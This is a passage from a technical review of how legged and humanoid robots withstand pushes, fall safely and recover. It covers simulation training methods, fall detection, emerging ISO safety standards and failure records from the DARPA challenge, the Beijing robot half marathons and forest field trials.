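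Tedrake argues that robots need better control, because today's hardware is already very capable when a person operates it remotely. That is good evidence against blaming the hardware. But it doesn't show that a robot could learn such control from recordings of positions alone, because the operator has a lifetime of experience with force. None of the engineers cites an experiment that would settle the question, and Agrawal and Tedrake each recommend their own line of research.

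The dispute is mainly about hands. For walking, a policy that outputs positions can still produce a compliant robot. Bolt's legs yield when pushed because the inner loop acts like a spring at each joint. This may be one reason why position-based policies work better for legs than for hands. But if the spring's stiffness is fixed, the robot can be soft in one direction and stiff in another, as the whiteboard task requires, only by constantly shifting its position targets.

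### Varying the simulation at random

Domain randomization, which varies properties such as friction and mass in simulation, stopped the real Bolt from collapsing. A robot has no sensor for most of these properties, so the policy has to learn movements that work across the whole range of values. The simulation doesn't have to match the real robot and floor exactly, as long as their properties fall within that range.

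Engineers use judgement to decide how widely to vary the training conditions. For the small two-legged robot TopA, *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* varied ground friction by 25 percent either way and the mass of each part by 10 percent, added errors to the sensor readings, and gave the robot sudden shoves of up to 2.5 metres per second. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) describes a policy trained under random forces on the hips, feet, pelvis and head, which switched on and off at random. Each of the paper's policies took about two days to train on one graphics card, though it learned most of its behaviour early on.

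In the simulated G1 trials by Zhang and colleagues, domain randomization raised the success rate under random disturbances from 77.3 to 94.4 percent but didn't help against the adversary.

Random variation rarely produces the worst sequence of events. In the first phase of TopA's training, 4,096 simulated robots each took 24 time steps per round for 1,000 rounds, a total of about 98 million steps. At 0.02 seconds per step, that is about 550 hours of walking. If TopA were vulnerable to a sequence of disturbances that occurs by chance once every 120 hours, as in the previous section's example, that sequence would come up four or five times, far too rarely to have much effect on what the policy learns.

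Randomization also can't supply what the simulation leaves out. On TopA, rods link the knee and the ankle, so the ankle's angle equals the ankle motor's angle minus the knee motor's. Many training simulations simplify such linkages by treating each joint as if it had its own motor. The researchers trained one policy with this simplification and another with the true linkage, using the same random variations for both.

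In simulation, modelling the leg's true linkage raised the average time to a fall from 4.8 to 8.5 seconds under constant forces of up to 30 newtons along each axis, about 15 percent of the 20 kg robot's weight. On the real robot, the policy trained with the true linkage finished a 100-metre indoor course over tiles and wood, through doorways and narrow corridors. The policy trained with a simplified leg couldn't finish it, so varying mass and friction hadn't made up for the wrong model of the leg.

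### Training on moving ground

Most training simulations include pushes but leave the ground still. In *Bridge the Gap*, Stasica, Bick and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to cross a 13-metre bridge of steel and concrete that bounces up and down about twice a second. They trained 15 policies, one for each combination of five gaits and three training conditions. In one condition the simulated bridge was rigid. In the other two it bounced at various rates, and the policy earned points for keeping the robot's body at a constant height, measured from the bridge in one condition and from the ground below in the other.

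On the simulated bouncing bridge, robots that had trained on a rigid one walked more slowly than commanded and drifted sideways fast enough that they would have fallen off in less than ten seconds. Robots that had trained on a bouncing bridge walked mostly straight. On a still bridge, however, they drifted slightly, while the robots trained on a rigid bridge did not. Making robots robust to one disturbance did reduce their precision somewhat in nominal conditions here, although Stasica and colleagues trained each policy only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

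For each policy they considered safe enough, the researchers then had the real robot cross the real bridge eight times while the bridge bounced and eight times while it was still. They left out one gait, the pace, because the robot might have fallen off. The robot moved more steadily with policies trained on a bouncing bridge, and the force on its feet was lowest with policies that had learned to keep it at a constant height above the bridge's surface. An operator corrected any sideways drift during these crossings, so the trials couldn't confirm the most dramatic result from the simulation.

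The bound, a gait in which the front legs move together and the back legs move together, performed poorly in simulation but was stable on the real bouncing bridge, so a simulation can rank policies in the wrong order.

### Training against an adversary

For TopA, the researchers trained the policy for 1,000 rounds with the true leg model. They then trained an adversary for 200 rounds with the policy fixed, then the policy for 200 rounds with the adversary fixed. They repeated this cycle five times. The adversary could change the speed commands, distort the robot's sense of which way is down and apply forces to its feet.

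Under the constant forces, the adversary raised the average from 8.5 to 9.7 seconds, a small gain compared with the one from the true leg model. Each test stopped after ten seconds, so the largest possible gain was 1.5 seconds, and the adversary produced about four fifths of that. A longer test might have shown a larger gain.

The difference was clearer when the researchers added random errors to the speed commands. At the highest level of error, the robot stayed up in 73 of 100 simulated runs after training against the adversary, compared with 12 of 100 after training without it. On the 100-metre course, the robot trained against the adversary finished in 3.1 minutes, while the other took about 6. The robot trained against the adversary also ran for 40 minutes at public demonstrations without intervention.

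The improvement took 2,000 extra rounds of training, half of them for the adversary. The researchers list the settings they kept the same for the policies they compared, and the length of training isn't among them, so some of the improvement may have come from longer training.

Disturbing the G1 constantly worked less well than disturbing it at chosen moments. According to Zhang and colleagues, a policy under constant attack can detect the attack from its sensor readings and learn to move cautiously, which hides its weaknesses without removing them. Rare strikes don't give the policy such a steady signal. But engineers have to set the adversary's penalty for each strike by trial and error. In the group's tests, the trained robot performed best at a penalty of about 0.1 and worse at 0.001 and 10.

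On real ground, with slopes of up to 30 degrees and steps 16 centimetres high, the G1 trained this way did better than the one trained with domain randomization. The latter often tripped on thin ridges where two kinds of ground met, because its laser map didn't show them. The ridges make the result more convincing because nobody had designed them as an attack.

The training didn't make the robot less precise either. In simulations without disturbances, its average speed error was 0.195 metres per second, compared with 0.206 for the robot trained with domain randomization.

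### Estimating what has changed

A policy that has no estimate of how slippery the floor is may have to make the robot walk cautiously on every floor. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes this as a drawback of domain randomization, which gives up some performance for robustness. *Online adaptation* is meant to avoid this loss by estimating friction, load and similar properties while the robot moves.

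In 2021, Ashish Kumar and colleagues used an influential early version, called rapid motor adaptation, to train a four-legged robot. They first trained a policy in simulation, giving it the true friction, load and other hidden properties. Then they trained a second network to infer a summary of those properties from the robot's recent movements. For example, if the legs move further than usual for the same command, the load is probably light or the floor slippery. The real robot could then adapt to load and friction without a sensor for either.

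Other policies now include similar estimates. Zhang and colleagues' policy for the G1 has a network that infers quantities the robot can't measure, such as the speed of its body, from past sensor readings. They don't report a test without this network, so its contribution is unknown. Both of the policies they compared on real ground apparently used it, and the one trained with domain randomization still failed more than half of its attempts on stairs, so estimating hidden quantities evidently wasn't enough to make that robot robust.

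Several recent trials add an estimator to a hand-designed controller instead. The estimator compares the measured motion with the motion that the model predicted:

unexplained force = mass × (measured acceleration − predicted acceleration)

If someone straps a 10 kg load to a robot whose model doesn't include it, the legs push with too little force and the body starts to sink. The estimator computes an extra downward force from this motion. The estimate settles at about 98 newtons, and the controller increases the legs' push by that amount.

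*A Three-Level Whole-Body Disturbance Rejection Control Framework for Dynamic Motions* (2025) tested a controller designed to counteract disturbances on a simulated four-legged Unitree A1 carrying a 10 kg load. The robot kept its body closer to the intended height of 31 centimetres than it did with standard control, and returned to its planned height faster when the motors lost torque for 0.2 seconds. *A Whole-Body Disturbance Rejection Control Framework for Dynamic Motions in Legged Robots* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on simulated two-legged and four-legged robots and on a real four-legged one, and reported that it remained stable under various disturbances. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* describes a controller that also learns a model of the disturbance and uses it to plan ahead.

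Estimating a force works better for a steady load than for a sudden push. Suppose an estimator removes 63 percent of its remaining error every 0.1 seconds. By the end of a push that lasts 0.12 seconds, its estimate has reached only 70 percent of the true force. After the push stops, the estimate takes time to fall, so the robot briefly leans against a force that is no longer there. A faster estimator reduces this lag but reacts more strongly to sensor noise. It also treats small errors in the model as outside disturbances, as in Doyle's example. The G1 controller that withstood 245 newtons avoided these problems because it received the exact force of each push from the simulation.

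### Why the results are hard to compare

Every push limit these trials give in newtons comes from a simulation. The researchers who pushed real humanoids either couldn't measure the force or don't report it. Simulated pushes also tend to be simpler than real ones. Weng and colleagues point out that a simulated force often keeps the same direction even as the robot turns during contact, and follows an idealized pattern over time. A real hand or shoulder slides off or loses contact as the robot moves away.

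Each team also chose its own disturbances, and no two teams chose the same ones. Li and colleagues pushed a simulated G1 while it walked slowly, and Ghansah and colleagues pushed one for a slightly shorter time while it stepped in place. Their results don't show which controller is better, even though both teams simulated the same model of robot. Teams also tend to test the kind of disturbance they trained for. TopA's adversary could change the speed commands, for instance, and its training helped most in a test with errors in those commands. Trials on real stairs, gravel and ridges have less of this problem because the ground doesn't depend on anyone's training settings.

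In most of these trials, the team that invented the method also built the version that the method outperformed, and may have spent more time tuning the new one. Weng and colleagues came closer to an independent test when they struck Digit with the same ram under three control programs, one of them the manufacturer's. Their ram reached its intended speed to within 0.1 metres per second, which no one can do by pushing or kicking a robot. But the three programs also differed in how often the robot stepped, how high it lifted its feet and how tall it stood, so the experiment couldn't show which of these differences mattered.

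Ranking these methods fairly would require trials on one real robot that change one method at a time and keep the gait and the measured pushes the same. For now, the evidence is strongest for adversarial training and for modelling the leg correctly. Adversarial training made a real humanoid more reliable in 100 attempts on ground that nobody had tuned to suit it, and TopA couldn't finish its course without a correct model of the leg.

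## Trials of methods that limit the harm when balance is lost

No method in these trials keeps a robot upright under every push, so engineers also have to plan for falls. The usual safety measure for machinery, an emergency stop that cuts the power, makes a factory arm safe but causes a biped to fall over. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop, and Prather and Keller point out that the robot could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

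Safety engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A Category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and a Category 2 stop brings it to rest but leaves the power on. A biped could sit down before its motors switch off (Category 1) or stand still while its balance controller keeps working (Category 2). Both require time and working motors, sensors and software. If a fault in the motors, sensors or software caused the emergency, the robot may have no safe way to stop.

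Most safety standards also require that a stop create no new hazards, according to Prather and Keller. But a walking humanoid may need to take another step or swing its arms to stop, and either movement could hit someone.

The simplest protection is distance between the robot and people. Prather and Keller describe one possible design, which they don't propose as a standard. When someone comes within a distance equal to the robot's height, the robot puts both feet down and stays almost still, posed so that it would fall away from that person if it lost power. For a humanoid of average height, 1.63 metres, this zone covers about 8 square metres. In a crowd with one person per square metre, about eight people would be inside it, and the robot couldn't fall away from all of them.

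Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that every humanoid the company has deployed works behind physical barriers. The company intends its fifth-generation robot to work without barriers, sharing a space with people at a safe distance.

### Detecting a fall before it happens

A robot can prevent or soften a fall only if it detects the problem early. For the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest in disaster-response tasks, Team WPI-CMU built a fall detector for its Atlas humanoid. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, explains how it works.

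The detector starts from the capture point, where the robot would have to place its support to come to rest. The usual formula assumes that nothing is pushing on the robot. If the robot's arm presses on a wall, the wall pushes back, so the team added a correction:

corrected capture point = x + v/ω + Δ, where Δ = F × h/(m × g)

F is the external horizontal force, m is the robot's mass, and the other symbols mean the same as in the pendulum model. Software estimates Δ from the difference between the measured motion and the motion the model predicts, so the estimate also includes any error in the assumed position of the centre of mass.

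Suppose the 50 kg example robot is drilling into a wall that pushes back with 40 newtons, and it keeps still by pressing harder with its heels. Its corrected capture point is less than 3 centimetres from the ends of its heels. Its ordinary capture point is 7.3 centimetres further forward, above the middle of its feet, which makes the robot look safer than it is.

Atkeson and colleagues compared this signal with simpler ones. The centre of mass is usually too late a warning because its position doesn't reflect the body's speed. When the example robot is pushed from behind with 20 newton-seconds, its capture point moves beyond its toes at once, so it must step to recover. Its centre of mass takes about 0.35 seconds to pass the toes, almost as long as a step takes.

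The centre of pressure is noisy and gives too many false alarms. It can also mislead during a recovery, because a robot brings its capture point back from the edge of its feet by pressing on the ground even closer to that edge. In one recorded near-fall, the centre of pressure moved away from the safe area while the robot was recovering, but the corrected capture point moved back towards the middle.

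That near-fall happened at the finals, when the robot's right forearm failed mechanically as it began to cut into a wall. The forearm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. When the corrected capture point left a safe region inside the support polygon, the software cancelled all arm movements and froze the robot's pose, but kept the balance controller running. This gave the operator time to bring the robot back to a safe position. In a rehearsal, the cage protecting the robot's head had caught on a door frame as the robot stepped sideways. The software detected the sideways force, kept both feet on the ground and stopped the robot.

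The team credits the detector with preventing two falls at the finals, but two cases are too few to estimate how often it would miss a fall or stop a robot unnecessarily. The design also relies on the robot's own actions causing the force, so that stopping removes the danger. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues argue that robots often push or pull themselves over and that researchers have paid too much attention to outside pushes. In a crowd, however, freezing wouldn't stop someone from pushing the robot again, and it might prevent the robot from taking the step it needs to stay upright.

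### Falling back to a simpler mode

Freezing is a form of *graceful degradation*, the opposite of brittleness. A system that degrades gracefully loses performance in stages as faults or disturbances get worse, but keeps its most important functions. For example, a biped in difficulty might walk more slowly, then stand still, then sit down and wait for a person to take over.

WPI-CMU chose from the start to have its robot walk at about 0.1 metres per second, taking 40-centimetre steps that lasted four seconds each, although it could walk reliably at 0.4. The slow gait let the robot pause at any point in a step, but it finished its first run only about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit. Walking slowly helps more with problems that build up gradually, such as a snagged arm, than with a shove, which a robot absorbs better by stepping quickly.

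Crouching makes a robot steadier and a fall less violent. If the example robot lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.45 metres, the largest push it can absorb without stepping rises from 16.5 to about 23 newton-seconds, and a fall releases half as much energy. But a crouching robot tips faster, so it has to react sooner. Sitting on a broad base is safer still, because the robot no longer needs power to stay upright.

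A person can take over only once the robot is stable. The example robot's balance errors double about every 0.2 seconds, far too fast for a remote operator to notice and correct them. At the finals, WPI-CMU's robot put one foot across two concrete blocks instead of on one. The controller kept it balanced, and the operators stopped it and then worked out how to continue. However, Atkeson and colleagues came to regard operator mistakes as the biggest threat to the robots' stability in the contest.

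A robot also has to cope with broken parts. The two electric forearms on WPI-CMU's robot rarely worked at the same time. Two-handed drilling was more robust than one-handed drilling when both forearms worked, but relying on it was a big mistake.

Stopping is a failure if the robot's job can't wait or if the robot blocks someone's way. A robot that freezes in a doorway during an evacuation blocks the exit, and one that stops halfway through lifting a patient leaves the patient stranded. Atkeson and colleagues consider a disaster robot useless if people have to rescue it. Designers must therefore decide both where and how a robot may stop.

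### Falling with less damage

Atkeson and colleagues reported that when Atlas robots fell in 2015, their joints often didn't move and their legs stuck up in the air. If the example robot's centre of mass drops 0.9 metres, the fall releases about 440 joules, as much as a 22 kg sack falling from two metres. A robot that bends its legs or puts out an arm can reduce the peak force by spreading the impact over a longer time.

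The Robot Report describes an early system, developed by a researcher named Hauser, that calculated where a small humanoid should put its hands to stop itself falling. To make the calculation fast enough, the software used only three angles: from foot to hip, from hip to shoulder and from shoulder to hand. This simplification works only if the robot doesn't twist as it falls.

Engineers can also train a policy to fall well. They start each simulated attempt with the robot already toppling and deduct points for hard impacts, especially on fragile parts such as the head. Agility and Boston Dynamics are teaching their bipeds to brace for falls, according to OODA Loop's *humanoid robots are learning to fall well*. But protecting the robot doesn't necessarily protect people nearby, since an arm it puts out to save its head could hit someone.

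### Getting back up

No biped that fell at the 2015 finals got up again by itself. Engineers now train policies for getting up, and Lu, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe one for four-legged robots in *FR-Net*. They trained it in simulation on 4,096 robots of different sizes and weights, each starting on its back in a random pose. The policy earned most of its points for turning the robot upright and reaching a normal standing posture. It lost points when the robot moved away from its starting place or pressed its knees against a vertical surface such as the front of a stair, which can send the robot rolling downhill. The terrain became more difficult as training went on.

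A second network uses the robot's last five sets of joint and body readings to estimate how its weight is distributed and which parts of its body are touching something. The robot doesn't use a camera to see the ground. During training only, a third network that evaluated the policy's progress also received the ground's true shape and friction.

The researchers then tested 2,048 simulated robots at each of ten levels of difficulty. A robot succeeded if it was standing stably within five seconds and less than a metre from where it had started. All the methods they compared succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the three easiest levels. On the hardest level, FR-Net succeeded 69.5 percent of the time on rough ground, 64.1 percent on beams and at least 58 percent on stairs and slopes. It succeeded 46.8 percent of the time on ground with gaps, and 35.5 percent when the researchers removed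 the estimate of the robot's weight.

A real Unitree Go2 got up in eleven settings, including grass, a foam cushion and steep stairs. When it was trained without the penalties for sideways knee forces and drifting, it rolled down the stairs. Lu and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made, so their success rates apply only to simulation.

The group's earlier controller shows how much success depends on the terrain. Lu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Adaptive Fall Recovery Controller for Quadrupeds on Complex Terrains*, tested it 50 times on each of eight simulated terrains, alongside a basic policy that used only the latest sensor readings:

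| Terrain | Adaptive controller | Basic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 98% | 96% |
| Sparse stones | 92% | 86% |
| Scattered obstacles | 86% | 88% |
| Stairs | 76% | 62% |
| Dense stones | 66% | 52% |
| Parallel beams | 64% | 44% |
| Single gaps | 62% | 42% |
| Raised beams | 60% | 20% |

With 50 trials per terrain, many of these rates could be off by 10 percentage points or more. The controllers performed about equally well on slopes and scattered obstacles, but the adaptive one was clearly better on raised beams.

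These results are weak evidence of how well humanoids can get up, because humanoids have to lift their bodies higher and balance on a smaller base. Lu and colleagues tested FR-Net's approach on a humanoid, the G1, but only in simulation. A policy that gets a robot up quickly may also endanger people nearby, and it doesn't prevent injuries from the fall itself.

### The ISO standard for balancing robots

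A proposal published by the British standards body BSI explains why balancing robots need a new safety standard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for personal care robots, ISO 13482, doesn't apply to industrial workplaces.

ISO approved work on the new standard, 25785-1, in May 2025. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 said in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it. They aimed to publish it around May 2028. It covers all robots that must balance actively, partly because the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is. Franklin cited falls after a power loss as an example of the new hazards the standard has to cover.

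By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting its committee on a draft safety standard for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance. A parallel project to adopt the standard in Europe began in January, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The draft deals with hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, and a planned second part will cover how companies install the robots in workplaces. ISO's public summary doesn't specify how hard a push a robot must withstand, how often it may fall or how it must stop.

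For robots used outside industry, including in public places, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. That standard calls for designers to minimize instability, but Prather and Keller note that the stability tests it cites are for wheelchairs.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028, which is a month before the standard is due. Standards aren't laws, as Franklin points out, but customers and regulators can require companies to meet them.

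Setting a limit on falls will be difficult. The most critical safety functions of industrial robots must typically have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A robot that takes a step every 0.4 seconds would meet that limit only if it fell less than once in nine billion steps. To be 95 percent confident of this, testers would need about three million hours of walking without a fall, which would take 1,000 robots four months of walking day and night. The limit for falls could be looser, because not every fall endangers someone.

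Prather and Keller argue that failure rates per hour are the wrong measure, because a robot can fall even when every part works as designed, for example on a slippery floor. They recommend adapting a method used to develop self-driving cars. Engineers using this method look for situations that a correctly working system can't handle.

### Standard tests and what they leave unmeasured

In September 2025, Prather and Keller wrote that nobody had published a standard test method specifically for humanoids. ASTM International's *Proposed ASTM Standard Supports Stability Performance of Legged Robots* describes a proposed test of how well legged robots withstand disturbances while walking. Bowen Weng, who led the experiments with the ram and the Digit robot, explained the test's purpose.

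The US standards institute NIST designed the tests for the DARPA contest, which it describes as the last rigorous comparison of humanoid robots' performance. In April 2026, NIST proposed a new set of basic tasks in its *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*. The tasks involve moving around, handling objects and working in confined spaces, but the proposal doesn't mention pushes or falls. Manufacturers could run the tests themselves, and NIST plans to publish combined results, so buyers might not learn how a particular robot performed.

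Prather and Keller propose tests that are more relevant to falls. Besides pushing a standing robot, testers would measure how well it balances while carrying loads, handling objects and interacting with people. In a separate test, they would deliberately make the robot fall or lose its balance, then record the impact forces, its final pose and how often and how quickly it recovers. A robot might also have to show that it can fall in a chosen direction, away from people.

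Comparing robots of different sizes requires some scaling. *Benchmarking Standing Stability for Bipedal Robots* (Juancastano, Espuela and colleagues, 2025) bases a standing test on the pendulum model and the capture point. In that model, a push of 10 newton-seconds uses up about 60 percent of the example robot's margin. The same push would use up nearly all the margin of a robot with equally long feet, half the weight and two thirds the height.

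In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed creating at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including methods for testing and grading the robots' capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

A fixed set of pushes would probably still miss weaknesses like the one the learned adversary found in ANYmal. Prather and Keller distinguish between showing that a robot can do a task safely and guaranteeing that it will. A guarantee would require checks on the controller, sensors and internal models as well as a good test score.

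Testers also lack a limit for how hard a humanoid may hit someone. Existing limits for robot arms that work beside people are based on when contact starts to hurt, but Prather and Keller say the equivalent for humanoids is completely unknown. The risk of injury also depends on where the robot hits a person. Pras Velagapudi of Agility told MIT Technology Review that a blow to the throat could seriously injure someone even at a fraction of the force a robot needs to carry a 15 kg bag.

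## Competitions and field work: how often robots fail, and from what

Unlike standard tests, where testers choose the disturbance, competitions and field trials expose robots to whatever is there, so their records can show what stops robots and, if someone kept count, how often. Most of the recorded failures began with something like a misjudged patch of ground, an operator's mistake, an overheated motor or a vine around a leg, and few began with a push.

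### The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

At the DARPA finals, robots had to drive a car, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, use a drill, cross rough ground or debris and climb stairs. Operators controlled them remotely. Teams had one run on each of two days, and many had practised in replicas of the course. Afterwards, Atkeson and colleagues, who had competed as Team WPI-CMU, asked the other teams what had gone wrong and why, and added observations from videos.

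Several behaviours that had worked during practice failed on the real course. The winning team, KAIST, had trouble because its drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain. Changes in friction caused problems for the robot CHIMP. WPI-CMU had to adjust several settings that had been stable in its replica of the course, perhaps because its robot was running on a battery for the first time. In an earlier DARPA project on legged locomotion, the team had seen behaviours that worked perfectly in the laboratory become erratic on a supposedly identical course at a DARPA site.

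Engineers had designed most of these controllers by hand, so the brittleness seen in 2015 didn't come from neural networks. WPI-CMU's software calculated joint torques from equations for the robot's whole body, and the other teams that used an Atlas balanced it in a similar way. Most teams wrote only one plan for each task, because they knew in advance what kind of door handle and valve to expect.

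Contact with the surroundings was particularly hard to handle with equations. In an early version of WPI-CMU's controller, the size of the problem to be solved changed whenever a foot landed or lifted. This made the commands jump, which could make the real robot shake. The team fixed this by keeping the size constant and phasing each contact force in or out over a short time. The same difficulty may explain why no robot at the finals held the stair railing or steadied itself with a hand on the wall, as a person would.

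Operator errors, software bugs and hardware failures caused more trouble than small mismatches with the practice course. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that extensive testing had missed, and one of these helped cause a fall on the stairs. WPI-CMU's robot ran for hours or at most days before some part failed, and its forearm motors overheated and shut down. Its operators also lost contact with it for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, in a zone where DARPA was supposed to provide full communications.

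Fear of falling limited how much the teams could test. At the rehearsal, IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most tasks because DARPA didn't allow safety ropes, and WPI-CMU believed a fall would wreck its robot.

CHIMP, a hybrid robot that could roll as well as use its limbs, was supposed to be safe from falling. It fell, while WPI-CMU's biped stayed up on both days of the competition. The two teams, both from Carnegie Mellon University, disagreed about whether speed was to blame, because CHIMP's operators had tried to go as fast as possible and WPI-CMU's had not. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that fast movement had made any robot fall, but hurrying did cause operators to make mistakes.

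The teams' reports give causes but not rates, because they don't count every attempt and fall. Atkeson and colleagues come closest to giving a rate when they judge that, among the teams that attempted every task, only CHIMP's and their own would have got through both days without physical help. The reports were also voluntary, and a team may not have known why its robot fell. The course had no crowd, so the contest can't show how much pushes matter where people stand close to a robot.

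### The Beijing half marathons

Ten years later, in April 2025, Beijing held the first half marathon for humanoid robots. The course included nine-degree slopes, gravel and grass, according to TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025). Only six of the 21 robots finished, according to Semafor's *Robots compete in Beijing half marathon* (2025). Yicai's *Robots Race Humans at World's First Marathon for Andorids in Beijing* counts four finishers within the four-hour time limit, so the other two presumably finished late.

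Teams could change batteries or hand over to a backup robot during the 21-kilometre race, subject to a 10-minute penalty, so a finish didn't mean that one robot had run the whole distance unaided. Caixin Global's *Beijing’s Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They’ll Be Back* (2025) reports that most teams swapped robots, and lists poor stability, overheating and limited batteries as the main problems. Operators followed closely behind the robots, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Humanoid Robots Just Raced Alongside Human Runners in a World-First Half-Marathon*.

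The winner, Tiangong Ultra, needed three battery changes and fell once. At half a metre per step, that is one fall in about 42,200 steps. One fall is too few to estimate the underlying risk precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 7,600 to 1 in 1.7 million per step. The other robots probably fell more often, since a robot that keeps falling is unlikely to win.

The second race, in April 2026, was much larger and much faster:

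| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's time | 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds | 50 minutes 26 seconds |
| Entrants | 20 teams or 21 robots | 102 teams, or just over 70 |
| Finishers | 6, of which 4 within the time limit | 47 |
| Share that finished | 29 percent | 46 percent, or up to 67 percent |

The times come from the Beijing Municipal Government's official accounts, *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) and *Who is Winner?* (2026). Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* reports that 47 of 102 teams finished, but Newsgd's *China's humanoid robot half marathon showcases nationwide industry momentum* reports that more than 70 teams took part. The larger number may include teams that registered but never started, since the city announced in March that more than 100 teams had applied.

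The winner was more than three times as fast as the year before, but it is unclear whether robots became much more reliable, because the number of starters is uncertain. If 102 teams started, the share of finishers rose from 29 to 46 percent. With only 21 robots in the first race, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. If only about 70 started, the rise was larger and is unlikely to be due to chance.

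Robots that navigated by themselves seem to have finished about as often as those with a human driver. Of the 47 finishers, 18 were autonomous and 29 were remote-controlled. Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026) puts the share of autonomous teams at 38 percent, or about 39 of the 102 teams. On these figures, 46 percent of each group finished. Stronger teams may have chosen autonomy, so the equal rates don't show that human drivers made no difference. Autonomous robots could also get human help in four kinds of situation, according to Li, a reporter for the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

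The scoring also favoured autonomous robots. The organizers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, so one of them would have needed to finish in about 42 minutes to beat the winner. A remote-controlled robot crossed the line first but lost the title to an autonomous one (Jones, 2026, *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*).

Some of the improvement in finishing may come from better cooling rather than better balance. Overheating had stopped robots in 2025, and the 2026 winner, made by the phone maker Honor, had a powerful liquid-cooling system, according to PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon, defeating the human world record*. Honor's robots took the first six places, so the 47 finishes were not all independent tests of different designs.

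Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race* (2026) reports that one robot fell flat at the start line and another bumped into a barrier. Photographs in Associated Press' *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing* (2026) show a robot crashing into a board just after the finish line and another on a stretcher. These anecdotes don't show how often robots failed. A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded its rule violations, battery swaps and penalties, so better data may exist. Together with a count of falls, those records would show how far a robot typically ran before it needed help.

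### Forests

Kirdwichai and Tarapore (2026, *ForEnt*) steered a four-legged Unitree Go2 through eight forest sites in Southampton, England, and recorded every time it got stuck. A trained policy moved its legs without using a camera. If the robot stopped, the operator kept commanding it forward for about three seconds before trying to free it, and lifted it out if it was still stuck after 10 to 15 seconds.

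Software flagged every stretch of more than three seconds in which the robot moved much more slowly than commanded, and a person then checked the video. In 1,698 metres, the robot got stuck 69 times:

| Type of entrapment | What happened | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | A swinging leg hit something rigid, usually the edge of a fallen log | 33 |
| Entanglement | Vines or other plants held a leg, usually at the knee | 21 |
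| Suspension | The body came to rest on a log or branch and the feet lost their grip | 10 |
| Soft soil | The feet sank into loose or waterlogged ground | 5 |

The average of one entrapment every 25 metres isn't typical for robots in forests, because Kirdwichai and Tarapore wanted to collect failures, so they looked for difficult ground and kept the robot's gait the same throughout. The rate also varied widely. In one run the robot walked 227 metres without getting stuck, and in another it got stuck 12 times in 200 metres. The proportions of each type of entrapment are more informative than the average, though they also depend on the sites. Nearly four fifths were trips or entanglements, in which something caught a moving leg.

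The robot's sensors often gave little warning. Kirdwichai and Tarapore tested a program that compares measured joint torques with predicted ones. It worked when the robot's body moved steadily, but its detection rate over all the recordings was only 17 percent. They also tested vision programs that used the first half of each run to learn which ground the robot could cross. In a run over waterlogged soil, none of these programs was right more than 20 percent of the time, because the soil looked firm.

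In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025) used ANYmal to map trees in Finland, Switzerland and the UK between May 2023 and July 2024. The robot planned its own path through a plot that an operator had marked out, and a safety operator took over when necessary. The results for 16 missions add up to 67 interventions in 4.1 kilometres, or one every 62 metres. Three of the missions needed no intervention.

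In most interventions, the operator drove the robot for less than 20 seconds or less than 5 metres. The 67 interventions mainly helped when the planning software couldn't find a path or wasn't making progress, so they are better evidence about navigation than about balance. ANYmal's lower rate doesn't show that it is more robust, because it was larger than the Go2 and could steer around obstacles, and the researchers counted any use of the controls as an intervention, whether or not the robot was stuck.

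The robot needed help more often in undergrowth. In Wytham Woods near Oxford, it needed help once every 108 metres in October 2023, on a plot with few plants on the ground, and once every 33 metres in June 2024, among plants about half a metre high. Plants may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers had changed the robot and some of its software in between, and the October figure is based on only two interventions. For the June trials they had also switched to a walking controller that doesn't use a map of the ground, because it coped better with dense undergrowth.

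The two worst failures came from ground that the robot couldn't judge from a distance. In Finland it sank up to its body in a bog, and in Switzerland it tripped in dense undergrowth and fell. The fall happened while an operator was steering the robot through an area where it couldn't work autonomously, so it probably isn't among the 67 interventions. In both Wytham Woods and Switzerland, the researchers had chosen plots with less undergrowth over denser areas. A forester mapping the denser areas would see more failures than the published rate suggests.

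### An inspection course

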